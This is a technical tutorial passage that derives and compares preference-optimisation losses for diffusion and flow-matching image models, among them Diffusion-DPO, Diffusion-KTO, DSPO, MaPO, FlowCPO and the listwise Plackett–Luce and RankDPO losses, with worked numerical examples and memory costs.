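Estimating this directly would still require many timesteps per pair, because −log σ of one random term is not an unbiased estimate of −log σ of the average. The way out is that −log σ is a convex function, which means that its value at an average is never greater than the average of its values. This is Jensen's inequality. Moving the average over timesteps and noised images outside therefore gives an upper bound:

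L ≤ E[−log σ(βT E[d_t(winner) − d_t(loser) | x_t])]

Training can now sample one timestep per pair, and the gradient will still be correct on average. The inner average, over the slightly cleaner image x_{t−1}, stays in place because it has an exact formula.

The bound can be loose. Suppose there are only two timesteps, and the quantities inside σ are 3 at one and −1 at the other. Their average is 1, which gives a path loss of 0.313. The bound instead averages the separate losses, 0.049 and 1.313, which gives 0.681. The two are equal only when the quantity inside σ is the same at every timestep, and they differ by at most one eighth of its variance across timesteps. Minimising the bound therefore favours a model that orders the pair correctly at each noise level, while the path loss would let a large margin at one level make up for a wrong order at another.

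This inequality applies to the loss after paths from the forward process have replaced the model's paths. Lai and colleagues apply it earlier, while the paths still come from the model, and obtain a true upper bound on the path loss. They then use the forward process to noise the images, so their practical loss has the same form and relies on the same approximation.

### From step probabilities to denoising errors

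The forward process also gives a distribution for x_{t−1} once x_t and the clean image are known. It is normal, and its mean depends on the true noise ε. The model's step is normal too, with a mean that depends in the same way on the predicted noise. If the trained and reference models use the same variance, as they do in the standard setup, everything cancels from the average log-ratio except squared distances between means, and those are proportional to denoising errors:

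E[d_t | x_t] = ω_t (‖ε − ε_ref(x_t, t, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²)

The expression in brackets is the implicit reward s. It is positive when the trained model predicts the noise better than the reference model does, and negative when it predicts it worse. With λ_t = α_t²/σ_t², the ratio of signal to noise, the weight is

ω_t = ½ (λ_{t−1}/λ_t − 1)

This reduction is exact. In practice, however, almost nobody uses the exact weight. On a typical schedule of 1,000 steps, it is more than a hundred times larger near the clean image than in the middle of the range. Kim and colleagues give every timestep the same weight, following common practice in ordinary diffusion training, and the derivation in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) notes the same custom. With a constant weight, the loss is no longer strictly an upper bound on anything earlier in the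 derivation. T and the constant weight are only multipliers, so they can be folded into β. What remains is the Diffusion-DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β(s_w − s_l))

Wang and colleagues use the same sign for s in their work on lists. Many other papers subtract the reference model's error from the trained model's and put a minus sign before β, which gives the same loss.

Flow matching needs one extra step, because its usual sampler is deterministic, so it has no step probabilities to compare. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, replace this sampler with a random one that produces the same distribution of images at every noise level. Its small steps are approximately normal, so the rest of the derivation carries over, with errors in the predicted velocity replacing errors in the predicted noise. They too set the timestep weight to a constant. But the squared velocity error is 4 times the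 squared noise error at t = 0.5 and 100 times at t = 0.9, so equal weights on velocity errors give high-noise timesteps much more influence than equal weights on noise errors would.

### One training step

The program needs two images and one timestep. It evaluates each of the two networks on each of the two noised images, which makes four evaluations:

```
input: prompt c, winner x_w, loser x_l, penalty strength β

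t     = random timestep, the same for both images
ε_w   = random normal noise
ε_l   = random normal noise
z_w   = α_t · x_w + σ_t · ε_w
z_l   = α_t · x_l + σ_t · ε_l

err_w = mean((ε_w − trained_model(z_w, t, c))²)
err_l = mean((ε_l − trained_model(z_l, t, c))²)

without gradients:
    ref_w = mean((ε_w − reference_model(z_w, t, c))²)
    ref_l = mean((ε_l − reference_model(z_l, t, c))²)

s_w   = ref_w − err_w
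s_l   = ref_l − err_l
loss  = −log(sigmoid(β · (s_w − s_l)))

change the trained model's weights to lower the loss
```

Each model must be given the same noised image, or s would mostly measure random differences in the noise. Lai and colleagues also use the same noise for the winner and the loser, which reduces the random variation in the difference between their s values. The sampler never runs during training, and only two of the four evaluations need gradients, but training a large model still takes a lot of compute. Lu and colleagues report about 250 H800 GPU-hours for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and about 420 on FLUX.1-dev.

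Suppose the reference model's error is 0.1203 on the noised winner and 0.1500 on the noised loser. After some training, the trained model's errors are 0.1200 and 0.1502. Then

s_w = 0.1203 − 0.1200 = 0.0003

s_l = 0.1500 − 0.1502 = −0.0002

With β = 2000, the scaled margin β(s_w − s_l) is 2000 × 0.0005 = 1. The model's implied probability of the recorded choice is σ(1) = 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. Changes of at most about 0.25% in the denoising errors move the probability from 50% to 73%.

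Because these differences are so small, β has to be large. Lu and colleagues use 2000 for FLUX.1-dev and 5000 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. These values are far larger than those for language models, partly because they include the factor T, often 1,000, and partly because the pseudocode averages the squared error over the entries of the image, while the derivation sums it. For a compressed image with 16,384 entries, as in Stable Diffusion 1.5, β = 2000 on the average is the same as β = 0.12 on the sum.

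### What the gradient does

The reference model is frozen, so only the trained model's errors contribute to the gradient. If p = σ(β(s_w − s_l)) is the implied probability of the recorded choice, then

∇L = β(1 − p)(∇err_w − ∇err_l)

A step against this gradient lowers the trained model's error on the winner and raises its error on the loser. Linear-DPO's analysis describes this as weighted fine-tuning: ordinary diffusion training on the winner, the reverse of it on the loser, and one shared weight for both. In the example, the weight 1 − p is 0.269. It depends only on the scaled margin:

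| Scaled margin | Implied probability | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Every pair starts at a margin of 0, because the two models are identical before training. A pair's gradient scales with 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the recorded choice. The pair therefore counts for less as the model's order comes to agree with the label, and for more if the order is wrong. At a margin of 3, p is already 95%, so the pair adds little to the gradient.

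The weight comes from one timestep and one draw of noise, so the same pair can count heavily in one training step and hardly at all in the next. Large batches average out much of this variation. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) uses 2,048 pairs per update.

The same rule gives mislabelled pairs a lasting influence, because a mislabelled pair gets the same weight as a difficult pair with the same margin. If a user clicked the worse image by accident and the model has learned to rank the two correctly, the pair may have a margin of −3, which gives it 20 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 3.

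Removing the weight is worse. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate when they trained it without the weight. Lai and colleagues give a simplified diffusion loss of this kind, which drops −log σ and minimises the winner's error minus the loser's, each measured relative to the reference. Han and colleagues point out that the corresponding signed loss for flow matching can be unbounded below, because the loser's error can grow without limit and keeps lowering the loss at the same rate. With −log σ in place, the loss can never fall below zero, and increasing the loser's error lowers it by less as the margin grows.

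The loss at a scaled margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), which always falls as m rises, so its gradient never reaches zero and no finite margin minimises it. This happens because each pair has only one result, as when fitting Bradley–Terry rewards to single choices. If four people had judged the same two images and three had chosen the first, the average loss would be lowest at a margin of log 3 ≈ 1.10, where the implied probability of choosing the first image is 75%. The gradient would push any larger margin back towards that value.

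The loss on a single pair sets no limit on the margin, although in real training the pairs share one set of weights, so the model can't widen every margin independently, and developers stop after a limited number of steps. Jiang and colleagues show the danger of having no limit in a small experiment with two-dimensional points. They trained a diffusion model on eight clusters, labelled four of them as preferred, and applied Diffusion-DPO to random pairs. The result deviated from the ideal distribution, and with long training the model overfitted and lost some of its variety. Wang and colleagues give each image a finite target by adding a quadratic penalty on s to their listwise loss.

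*Linear-DPO* raises nearly the opposite concern. At β = 2500, a difference of only 0.002 between s_w and s_l reduces the gradient weight to 0.007. The paper argues that image models need many small improvements in detail, and that the weight fades before training has made them. Both problems follow from the same curve, since the weight becomes very small without reaching zero. Which one matters more depends on β, the learning rate and the length of training.

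Raising β can make an update larger or smaller, because β appears both in front of the weight and inside it. For the pair in the example, raising β from 2000 to 5000 lowers the full multiplier β(1 − p) from 538 to 379. If the two implicit rewards were swapped, so that the model ordered the pair wrongly, the same change would raise the multiplier from 1,462 to 4,621. Raising β therefore concentrates training on the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly.

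The loss also depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. With s_w = −0.0010 and s_l = −0.0015, the scaled margin at β = 2000 is again 1 and the loss is again 0.313, but the trained model now denoises the preferred image worse than the reference model does. The loss can therefore fall while the preferred images become less likely, which is called likelihood displacement.

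## Other losses for pairs and single ratings

Diffusion-DPO needs two images for each prompt, a label that says which is better, and a frozen copy of the model. Researchers have since proposed losses that do without one of these or make different use of the loser. The simplest ignores the losers and continues ordinary diffusion training on the winners:

L = err_w

This is supervised fine-tuning. It uses no reference model and no margin, so training can't lower the loss by sacrificing the winners.

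### Training on good images alone

How well training on good images works depends on where the images come from. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic v2. The model's average PickScore rose from 20.39 to 20.66, slightly below Diffusion-DPO's 20.79, and its aesthetic score rose from 5.28 to 5.50, above Diffusion-DPO's 5.38. *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same kind of training made the stronger SDXL worse, lowering its PickScore from 22.4 to 22.0 and its HPSv2.1 score from 30.0 to 29.6.

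Fine-tuning moves a model towards its training images whether or not they are better than what it already makes. Some of the images in Pick-a-Pic come from generators older than SDXL, which may explain the decline. Han and colleagues instead selected good images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's own output, and fine-tuning on them raised that model's GenEval score from 0.59 to 0.74.

CRAFT, the strongest recent form of supervised fine-tuning, also uses the model's own images. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, took 10,000 prompts, had a language model write more detailed versions of them, and generated images from both. They scored every image against the original prompt with HPSv2.1, PickScore and an aesthetic model. A prompt's images stayed in the pool only if a rewritten version had beaten the original on all three scores. From the 2,312 images that remained, they trained on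 the 100 with the highest combined score. The loss multiplies each image's denoising error by its advantage A:

L = A · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

Here c is the original prompt, so the model learns to produce from a plain prompt what it previously produced from a detailed one.

Sun and colleagues claim that training on 100 images beats methods trained on thousands of preference pairs and is 11 to 220 times faster. Fine-tuning SDXL took about 4 GPU-hours on H100s, against 638 for Diffusion-DPO. But these figures exclude the work of generating and scoring roughly 50,000 candidate images and, as with Syn-Pic, the human choices behind the reward models.

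The improvement carries over to ImageReward, a score that was not used in the selection. On prompts from HPDv2, CRAFT raised SDXL's average ImageReward from 0.82 to 1.31, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 1.04.

Whether picking the best 100 images matters is less clear. In a separate test on SDXL, training on the top 100 gave an HPSv2.1 score of 33.23, compared with 33.10 for 500 images drawn at random from the same pool and 32.20 for the whole pool. A random sample has the same average quality as its pool, so image quality cannot explain the gap between the random sample and the whole pool. Overtraining may have contributed, because training ran for 1,000 steps on the whole pool, 500 on the random sample and 200 on the top 100.

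### Good and bad marks without pairs

Diffusion-KTO, the method that Li and colleagues propose, also learns from bad images but does not need a good image for the same prompt. Each training example is one image with a mark, such as a like or a dislike. The loss is

L = −U(y(βs − z))

where y is +1 for a good image and −1 for a bad one, and s is the implicit reward. The reference point z is the average of βs over unrelated images in the batch, or zero if that average is negative. Training therefore raises the implicit reward of good images above the reference point and pushes that of bad images below it.

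The utility function U determines which images count most. Li and colleagues got the best results with U = σ, which follows the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory that people judge gains and losses from a reference point and become less sensitive further from it. If u is the quantity inside U, an image's weight in the gradient is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which is 0.25 at u = 0 and 0.045 at both 3 and −3. With U = log σ, which has the shape of the Diffusion-DPO loss, the weight at −3 is 0.953. The sigmoid therefore reduces the influence of a wrong mark once the model has learned the opposite, but it also reduces the influence of a correct mark on an image that the model still gets badly wrong.

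Another drawback of single ratings is that the prompt's term Z(c) doesn't cancel as it does with pairs, and z is not specific to the prompt. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* gives the example of a model that may learn to avoid cats if many of the bad images happen to show them.

Li and colleagues tested Diffusion-KTO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They split up the pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 and marked an image as good if a user had preferred it at least once, which gave 237,530 good images and 690,538 bad ones. They drew 80% of the training samples from the good images. In a study with 300 responses in all, crowd workers preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to Diffusion-DPO's in 69% of comparisons and to those from supervised fine-tuning in 72%. Its images had higher PickScores than Diffusion-DPO's on 62% of the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, but on only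 53% of the prompts in another set, PartiPrompts.

All these marks came from side-by-side comparisons. Likes on a website may be noisier, and the experiment does not show how well the method would work with them. Diffusion-KTO also keeps the frozen reference model in memory, so it makes data collection easier but does not reduce the hardware needed.

### Keeping the pairs but changing the comparison

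In *DSPO*, Zhu, Xiao and Honavar (2025) keep both the pairs and the reference model but change what the network has to predict. Ordinary diffusion training is a form of score matching, and they keep this objective for preference training. The score is the direction in which a small change to a noised image would raise its log-probability fastest, and the best noise prediction is the score multiplied by −σ_t. They object that Diffusion-DPO borrows its loss from language models and then minimises only an upper bound on it.

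The new target is the score of images given that people prefer them. *Seeing Through Preferences* summarises the derivation: by Bayes' rule, this target is the ordinary score plus the gradient of log P, where P = σ(β(s_w − s_l)) is the model's implied probability of the recorded choice. In terms of noise predictions on the noised winner, the loss becomes

L = ω_t ‖ε_θ − ε − k(ε_θ − ε_ref)‖², with k = γ(1 − P)

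where ω_t weights the timesteps and γ sets the strength of the preference, with β folded into it.

With k = 0, this is supervised fine-tuning on the winner. For a fixed k between 0 and 1, the loss reaches zero when

ε_θ = ε_ref + (ε − ε_ref)/(1 − k)

At k = 0.5, the trained model's prediction must be twice as far from the reference model's prediction as the true noise is. DSPO amplifies the difference between the winner and the reference model's prediction with the same formula that classifier-free guidance uses to amplify the effect of the prompt. The loser appears only in P, where it helps set the size of the amplification, so the loss has no separate term that rewards a larger error on the loser.

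On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Zhu and colleagues report that DSPO had the best win rates of the methods they compared on three datasets, as judged by reward models. On SDXL, *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that PickScore scored DSPO's images higher than the original model's for 70% of Pick-a-Pic prompts, while an aesthetic model did so for only 48%.

MaPO, from Hong and colleagues, removes the reference model. Suppose the preferred images are pixel art and the reference model finds photographs far more likely. Diffusion-DPO only asks the trained model to favour pixel art more than the reference model did, and a model can satisfy that while still producing photographs. Hong and colleagues call this reference mismatch. Their loss compares the two images directly:

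L = err_w − κ log σ(T(φ_w − φ_l)), with φ = e/(exp(e) − 1)

Here e is the trained model's average denoising error on an image, T is the number of timesteps and κ weights the second term. The function φ is close to 1 when the error is small and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the winner, and the second trains the model to have a lower error on the winner than on the loser.

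Without a reference model, however, the comparison depends on how hard each image is to denoise as well as which one the person preferred. A crowd is harder to denoise than a clear sky, however good the picture. Diffusion-DPO removes this difference by subtracting the reference model's error. In the earlier pair, the reference errors were 0.1203 on the winner and 0.1500 on the loser. With T = 1,000 and equal timestep weights, MaPO's margin for this pair is about 14 before any training, so the second term has almost no gradient. If the person had chosen the other image, the margin would be about −14 and the term would have nearly its full weight.

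MaPO's benefit appears when the mismatch is large. Hong and colleagues used SDXL to generate 1,000 pairs in which the winner was a cartoon or pixel art and the loser was realistic. They then trained SDXL on these pairs, and GPT-4o rated MaPO's images above those of Diffusion-DPO and supervised fine-tuning in at least 73% of cases for cartoons and nearly all cases for pixel art. On Pick-a-Pic v2, where the mismatch is mild, automatic scores were close: MaPO reached 31.2 on HPSv2.1 and 22.5 on PickScore, against 31.1 and 22.7 for Diffusion-DPO. Visitors to a public comparison site saw a larger difference, ranking MaPO 7th of 25 models and Diffusion-DPO 20th. At equal batch size, MaPO also cut training time by 14.5% and peak memory, not counting the model itself, by 17.5%.

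### Demonstrations against the model's own samples

Sometimes the only data are examples of what people want. Diffusion-DRO, the method in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, uses these demonstrations as winners and the model's own samples as losers:

L = max(m, s_own − s_demo)

Here s_demo is the implicit reward on a noised demonstration. For s_own, a recent copy of the model runs the sampler partway to get a noisy image, and that copy's noise prediction replaces the true noise. The threshold m is negative. Once s_demo exceeds s_own by more than |m|, the loss is flat, so the example has no further effect on training.

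This hard stop replaces the sigmoid. Just after an update, the sampling copy matches the trained model, so the term for the model's own samples has no gradient and training amounts to supervised fine-tuning. Once the two models differ, that term pushes them further apart, and without the threshold it could do so indefinitely.

The "ranking" in the method's full name, Diffusion Denoising Ranking Optimization, means placing demonstrations above the model's own samples. The method does not train on ranked lists. Its data preparation sorts images by score across the whole dataset to find the best ones, but never orders several images for one prompt.

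The main experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 used 500 demonstrations chosen from Pick-a-Pic v2 with HPSv2. Diffusion-DRO had a higher PickScore than Diffusion-DPO on 78% of the test prompts. The figure fell to 64% against a version of Diffusion-DPO that started with supervised fine-tuning on the same 500 images, so much of the original advantage came from the selected images. Human judges preferred Diffusion-DRO to this stronger version in 57% of comparisons. Diffusion-DRO takes more compute to train because it needs partial sampling and three networks: the trained model, the sampling copy and the reference model.

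### Fitting the losers with a mirrored model

Han and colleagues connect many of these losses for flow-matching models through the divergence each loss minimises. Let p⁺ be the distribution of good images and p⁻ that of bad ones. The reverse divergence KL(p ‖ p⁺) averages over images that the model p generates, while the forward divergence KL(p⁺ ‖ p) averages over the good images, so it suits a fixed dataset. Supervised fine-tuning on winners minimises the forward divergence and does not use the losers. Maximising the reward is equivalent to minimising KL(p ‖ p⁺) − KL(p ‖ p⁻). Han and colleagues class the flow-matching version of Diffusion-DPO as an implicit, offline form of this reverse type.

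Their own loss, FlowCPO, uses the forward divergence for both good and bad images. Let v_θ be the trained model's predicted velocity and v_old the prediction of a moving average of its recent weights. Two mixtures lie at equal distances on either side of v_old:

v⁺ = (1 − b) v_old + b v_θ

v⁻ = (1 + b) v_old − b v_θ

Training fits the first to the winners and the second to the losers, where u is the true velocity ε − x_0:

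L = ‖v⁺ − u_w‖² + λ‖v⁻ − u_l‖²

When v⁻ moves towards a loser, v_θ has to move the opposite way. At b = 1, the second term reaches zero at v_θ = 2v_old − u_l, so each update pushes v_θ towards a finite target. Both terms are squares, so the loss cannot fall below zero. With b = 1 and λ = 1, the loss equals, up to a constant, the winner's error minus the loser's, plus twice the squared distance between v_θ and v_old on the noised loser.

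On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with pairs generated by the original model, FlowCPO reached 0.84 on GenEval, compared with 0.81 for the flow-matching version of Diffusion-DPO and 0.74 for supervised fine-tuning on the winners. On Open Image Preferences, whose images come from other generators, the best FlowCPO setting scored 0.70 on GenEval and supervised fine-tuning scored 0.67. But supervised fine-tuning had the higher PickScore, 22.64 against 22.46 at the same guidance strength. A model may learn less from losing images when they show another generator's mistakes.

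### Matching the loss to the data

These experiments use different base models, datasets and judges, so the losses cannot be ranked by their win rates. The available data and memory are a more reliable basis for narrowing the choice of loss.

| Data at hand | Loss to try | Networks during training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs close to what the model already makes | Diffusion-DPO or DSPO | Trained model, reference model |
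| Pairs whose preferred style is far from the model's | MaPO | Trained model |
| Pairs generated by a flow-matching model itself | FlowCPO | Trained model, moving average |
| Single images marked good or bad | Diffusion-KTO | Trained model, reference model |
| Demonstrations only, little memory | Supervised fine-tuning | Trained model |
| Demonstrations only, more memory | Diffusion-DRO | Trained model, reference model, sampling copy |
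| Prompts and reward models, no labelled images | CRAFT | Trained model, after generating and scoring a pool |

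## Training on ranked lists

When someone has ranked several images for one prompt from best to worst, training can use the whole ranking instead of one pair at a time. This requires assuming a model of how people produce rankings, usually the Plackett–Luce model (Luce, 1959; Plackett, 1975).

### Repeated choice of the best image

The Plackett–Luce model describes a ranking as a series of choices. A person picks the best image from the whole list and sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and continues until one image is left. At each choice, the probability of picking an image is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Number the images 1 to K from best to worst. The probability of the ranking is then a product over the K − 1 choices:

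P(1, 2, …, K) = ∏_{i=1}^{K−1} exp(r_i) / [exp(r_i) + exp(r_{i+1}) + … + exp(r_K)]

For three images with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the probability of picking the best one first is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67. The probability of picking the second-best next is 2.72/(2.72 + 1) = 0.73, so the full ranking has probability 0.49. If the rewards were equal, each of the six orders would have probability 0.17.

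For two images, the Plackett–Luce model is the same as the Bradley–Terry model, because the probability that image 1 ranks first is exp(r_1)/[exp(r_1) + exp(r_2)] = σ(r_1 − r_2). The models also agree on any pair in a longer list, where image A ranks above image B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), whatever other images the list contains.

The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the relative odds of choosing between two images don't depend on the rest of the list, which is not always realistic. Suppose a person likes a photograph and a painting equally, so each has an even chance of coming first. If a near-copy of the painting is added to the list, the model gives each of the three images a one-in-three chance of coming first, but the person would still put the photograph first about half the time. This can easily happen because images that one model generates for the same prompt often look alike.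 *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) cites recent work on language models that allows other assumptions, including Mallows-type models. A Mallows model starts from one central ranking and makes any other ranking less likely the more pairs it reverses.

### The Diffusion-LPO loss

Substituting β log(p_θ/p_ref) + β log Z(c) for each reward, as in the pairwise derivation, turns the ranking probability into a training loss. At each stage of the ranking, the factor exp(β log Z(c)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues had already derived this listwise loss for language models in an appendix to their paper on the pairwise loss.

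The remaining steps are the same as for Diffusion-DPO. Noised copies of the recorded images stand in for the model's own denoising paths, and each log-ratio becomes an implicit reward s:

L = Σ_{i=1}^{K−1} { log[exp(βs_i) + exp(βs_{i+1}) + … + exp(βs_K)] − βs_i }

For pairs, the average over timesteps could move outside the loss because −log σ is convex. The listwise loss is also convex, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a convex function of the implicit rewards, subtracting βs_i keeps it convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. Training can therefore draw one timestep for the whole list and still minimise an upper bound on the loss. Each of the K − 1 choices adds a gap between the loss and the bound, so the bound can be looser for long lists.

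The loss is convex in the implicit rewards but not in the weights of a neural network. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves convexity in the weights for log-linear models, a much simpler class.

Bai and colleagues call the method Diffusion-LPO and presented it at ICLR in 2026. They train models including SDXL on their merged lists of user feedback, and test the method on text-to-image generation, image editing and personalised preferences. They report that Diffusion-LPO consistently beats pairwise DPO baselines on visual quality and agreement with preferences.

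Part of that advantage could come from the merging. A merged list also contains comparisons that users never made but which follow by transitivity. A pairwise loss on the original pairs omits these, so a fair test of the loss would give both methods the same merged comparisons. Wang and colleagues describe Diffusion-LPO as the closest earlier method to their own but did not include it in their experiments.

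Search engines and recommender systems had used the same likelihood for years to learn to order results. *Follow the Winners* (2026) points out that these older methods lack the KL penalty that keeps a model close to its reference.

### How strongly each image is pushed

Suppose four images, A to D, are ranked from best to worst. At the start of training, every scaled reward βs is zero. An image's push is defined here as the negative derivative of the loss with respect to its scaled reward. A positive push lowers the trained model's denoising error on that image, and a negative push raises it.

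Under the Plackett–Luce loss, an image gains 1 for the choice it wins and loses the probability that the model gave it at every choice in which it took part. With equal rewards, those probabilities are 1/4 at the first choice, 1/3 at the second and 1/2 at the third:

A: 1 − 1/4 = +0.75

B: 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 = +0.42

C: 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.08

D: −1/4 − 1/3 − 1/2 = −1.08

The loss therefore pushes the last image down harder than it pushes the first one up. A wins the first choice and leaves the list, so it appears in only one term of the loss, while D appears in all three and loses each time. The push on the first image never exceeds 1, and the imbalance grows with the length of the list. With 10 images, the first gets +0.90 and the last −1.93, and with 30 images they get +0.97 and −2.99.

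This imbalance comes from the assumption that people pick the best image first. If they removed the worst image first, then the next worst, the same ranking would give pushes of +1.08, +0.08, −0.42 and −0.75. A ranking alone does not show which assumption fits better. The imbalance fades as the model learns the order. When the scaled rewards reach 3, 1, −1 and −3, the pushes on A and D are +0.135 and −0.137.

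The gradients of the loss with respect to the four implicit rewards always add up to zero, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the loss unchanged. As with pairs, the loss can therefore fall while the trained model denoises even the best image worse than the reference model does.

### Using every pair

The simplest alternative applies the Diffusion-DPO loss to every pair in the list and adds up the results. With the better image first in each pair, so that i < j, this gives

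L = −Σ_{i<j} log σ(β(s_i − s_j))

Four images, ranked from A (best) to D (worst), make six pairs. At the start of training, each pair adds a push of +0.5 to its winner and −0.5 to its loser. A wins three pairs and gets +1.5, while B wins two and loses one and gets +0.5. C gets −0.5 and D gets −1.5, so the best and worst images get equally strong pushes in opposite directions.

The all-pairs loss treats the pairwise results as independent, so it doesn't correspond to the probability of a ranking. With four images, the six pairwise results can combine in 64 ways, but only 24 of these are rankings and the other 40 contain cycles. If a person has put A above B and B above C, A above C adds no information, yet the loss counts it as another observation. Long lists also receive more weight, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of images. Dividing each list's loss by its number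 of pairs corrects this weighting.

The all-pairs loss has a practical advantage when rankings are incomplete or contain ties, because the program can leave out any pair whose order is unknown.

### Weighting pairs by their place in the ranking

RankDPO, the ranking loss that Karthik and colleagues developed with Syn-Pic, keeps all the pairs but gives them different weights:

L = −Σ_{i<j} Δ_ij log σ(β(s_i − s_j))

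Karthik and colleagues' own formula is inconsistent about which index marks the better image. Here i is always the better one. The weight is

Δ_ij = |G_i − G_j| · |1/log(1 + i) − 1/log(1 + j)|

with the gain G_i = 2^φ_i − 1, where φ is the share of reward-model comparisons that the image won.

The weight comes from discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of the quality of search results. This measure divides each item's gain by log(1 + rank) and sums over the items, so good items count for more near the top. Δ_ij is how much the measure would fall if images i and j swapped places in the correct ranking. *LiPO* had earlier applied this kind of weighting to language models, taking it from the ranking method LambdaRank.

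Suppose images A to D have φ = 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the weights are:

| Pair | Difference in gain | Difference in rank discount | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D (1, 4) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| A and C (1, 3) | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| A and B (1, 2) | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| B and D (2, 4) | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| B and C (2, 3) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| C and D (3, 4) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

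The pairs with A account for 87% of the total weight, mostly because of the rank discount. C and D differ more in gain than B and C do, but their pair has a smaller weight because it is at the bottom of the list. Changing the base of the logarithm would multiply every weight by the same constant. The weights depend only on the labels, so they stay the same throughout training. If two images have the same φ, their pair has zero weight, so ties don't contribute to the loss.

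At the start of training, a pair with weight Δ pushes its winner by +Δ/2 and its loser by −Δ/2. The three losses therefore treat the same ranking quite differently:

| Image | Plackett–Luce | All pairs | RankDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | +0.75 | +1.50 | +0.62 |
| B | +0.42 | +0.50 | −0.01 |
| C | −0.08 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| D (worst) | −1.08 | −1.50 | −0.40 |

The learning rate can make up for differences in the overall size of the pushes, so their proportions matter more. D receives 93% of the total downward push under the Plackett–Luce loss, compared with 75% under the all-pairs loss and 65% under RankDPO. A receives 64% of the upward push under Plackett–Luce, 75% under all pairs and all of it under RankDPO. B, the second-best image, receives almost no push under RankDPO, because the downward push from its comparison with A slightly outweighs the upward push from its comparisons with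 C and D.

Plackett–Luce concentrates on making the worst image less likely, while RankDPO concentrates on making the best one more likely. If the second-best image is also worth imitating, Plackett–Luce or a loss over all pairs is the more natural choice. If the lower images are all poor and their order is unreliable, RankDPO mostly ignores that order, which does little harm. In Karthik and colleagues' tests on SDXL, RankDPO gave a small gain over Diffusion-DPO.

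### Incomplete rankings

Many datasets record only part of a ranking. Pick-a-Pic sessions, for example, often establish the winner but not the order of the other images. The Plackett–Luce loss can handle this by stopping after the first choice, so that it assumes nothing about the order of the rest. With four images, the winner then gets a push of +0.75 and each of the others −0.25.

Annotators can also mark both ends of the list. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes annotators choosing the best and worst of several images that the image generator Qwen-Image had made from different random seeds, or reporting that all were unsatisfactory. The developers then trained with a pairwise loss on the best and worst images. With four images, those two choices order every pair except the two middle images, so an all-pairs loss could use five comparisons instead of one without extra labelling.

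The Plackett–Luce likelihood is harder to compute when people select several images without ordering them, because it adds up the probabilities of every order the selected images could have had. Five selected images have 120 possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. *Mult-DPO* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, calls this sum infeasible even for moderate numbers of selected items.

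Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sell It Before You Make It*, avoid the sum in a system for merchants on Alibaba's shopping platforms. A merchant describes a garment, sees a group of generated images and selects the ones they like. The loss compares each selected image with all the rejected ones, but not with the other selected images:

L = Σ_{selected p} log[1 + Σ_{rejected n} exp(β(s_n − s_p))]

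Each term in the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that image p would be chosen over all the rejected images in a single choice. In their derivation, Lin and colleagues add these probabilities to get a joint probability, but the sum could exceed 1. Their final loss adds the logarithms instead, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, the correct operation if the choices are independent.

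Lin and colleagues tested the loss together with an extra network that adapts the generator to each user. On Alibaba's data, the full system scored 26.44 on their own reward model, compared with 25.03 for pairwise DPO. On Pick-a-Pic, it reached a PickScore of 21.65, compared with 21.13. The Pick-a-Pic gain probably has nothing to do with lists. They report two measures of ranking accuracy for seven reward models on that dataset, and the two measures are related exactly as they would be if every group contained two images. With two images, their loss is the same as Diffusion-DPO's. The personalised network, or some other difference in training, is therefore a more likely explanation. The Alibaba result could reflect the loss, the network or both.

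### Memory and list length

A listwise loss requires the implicit rewards of all the images in a list at once, because each image's contribution to the gradient depends on the others' rewards. As with pairs, both the trained model and the reference model process every noised image, but only the trained model's evaluations need gradients.

| Images in the list | Network evaluations | Evaluations with gradients | Pairs in the list |
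|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 45 |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 435 |

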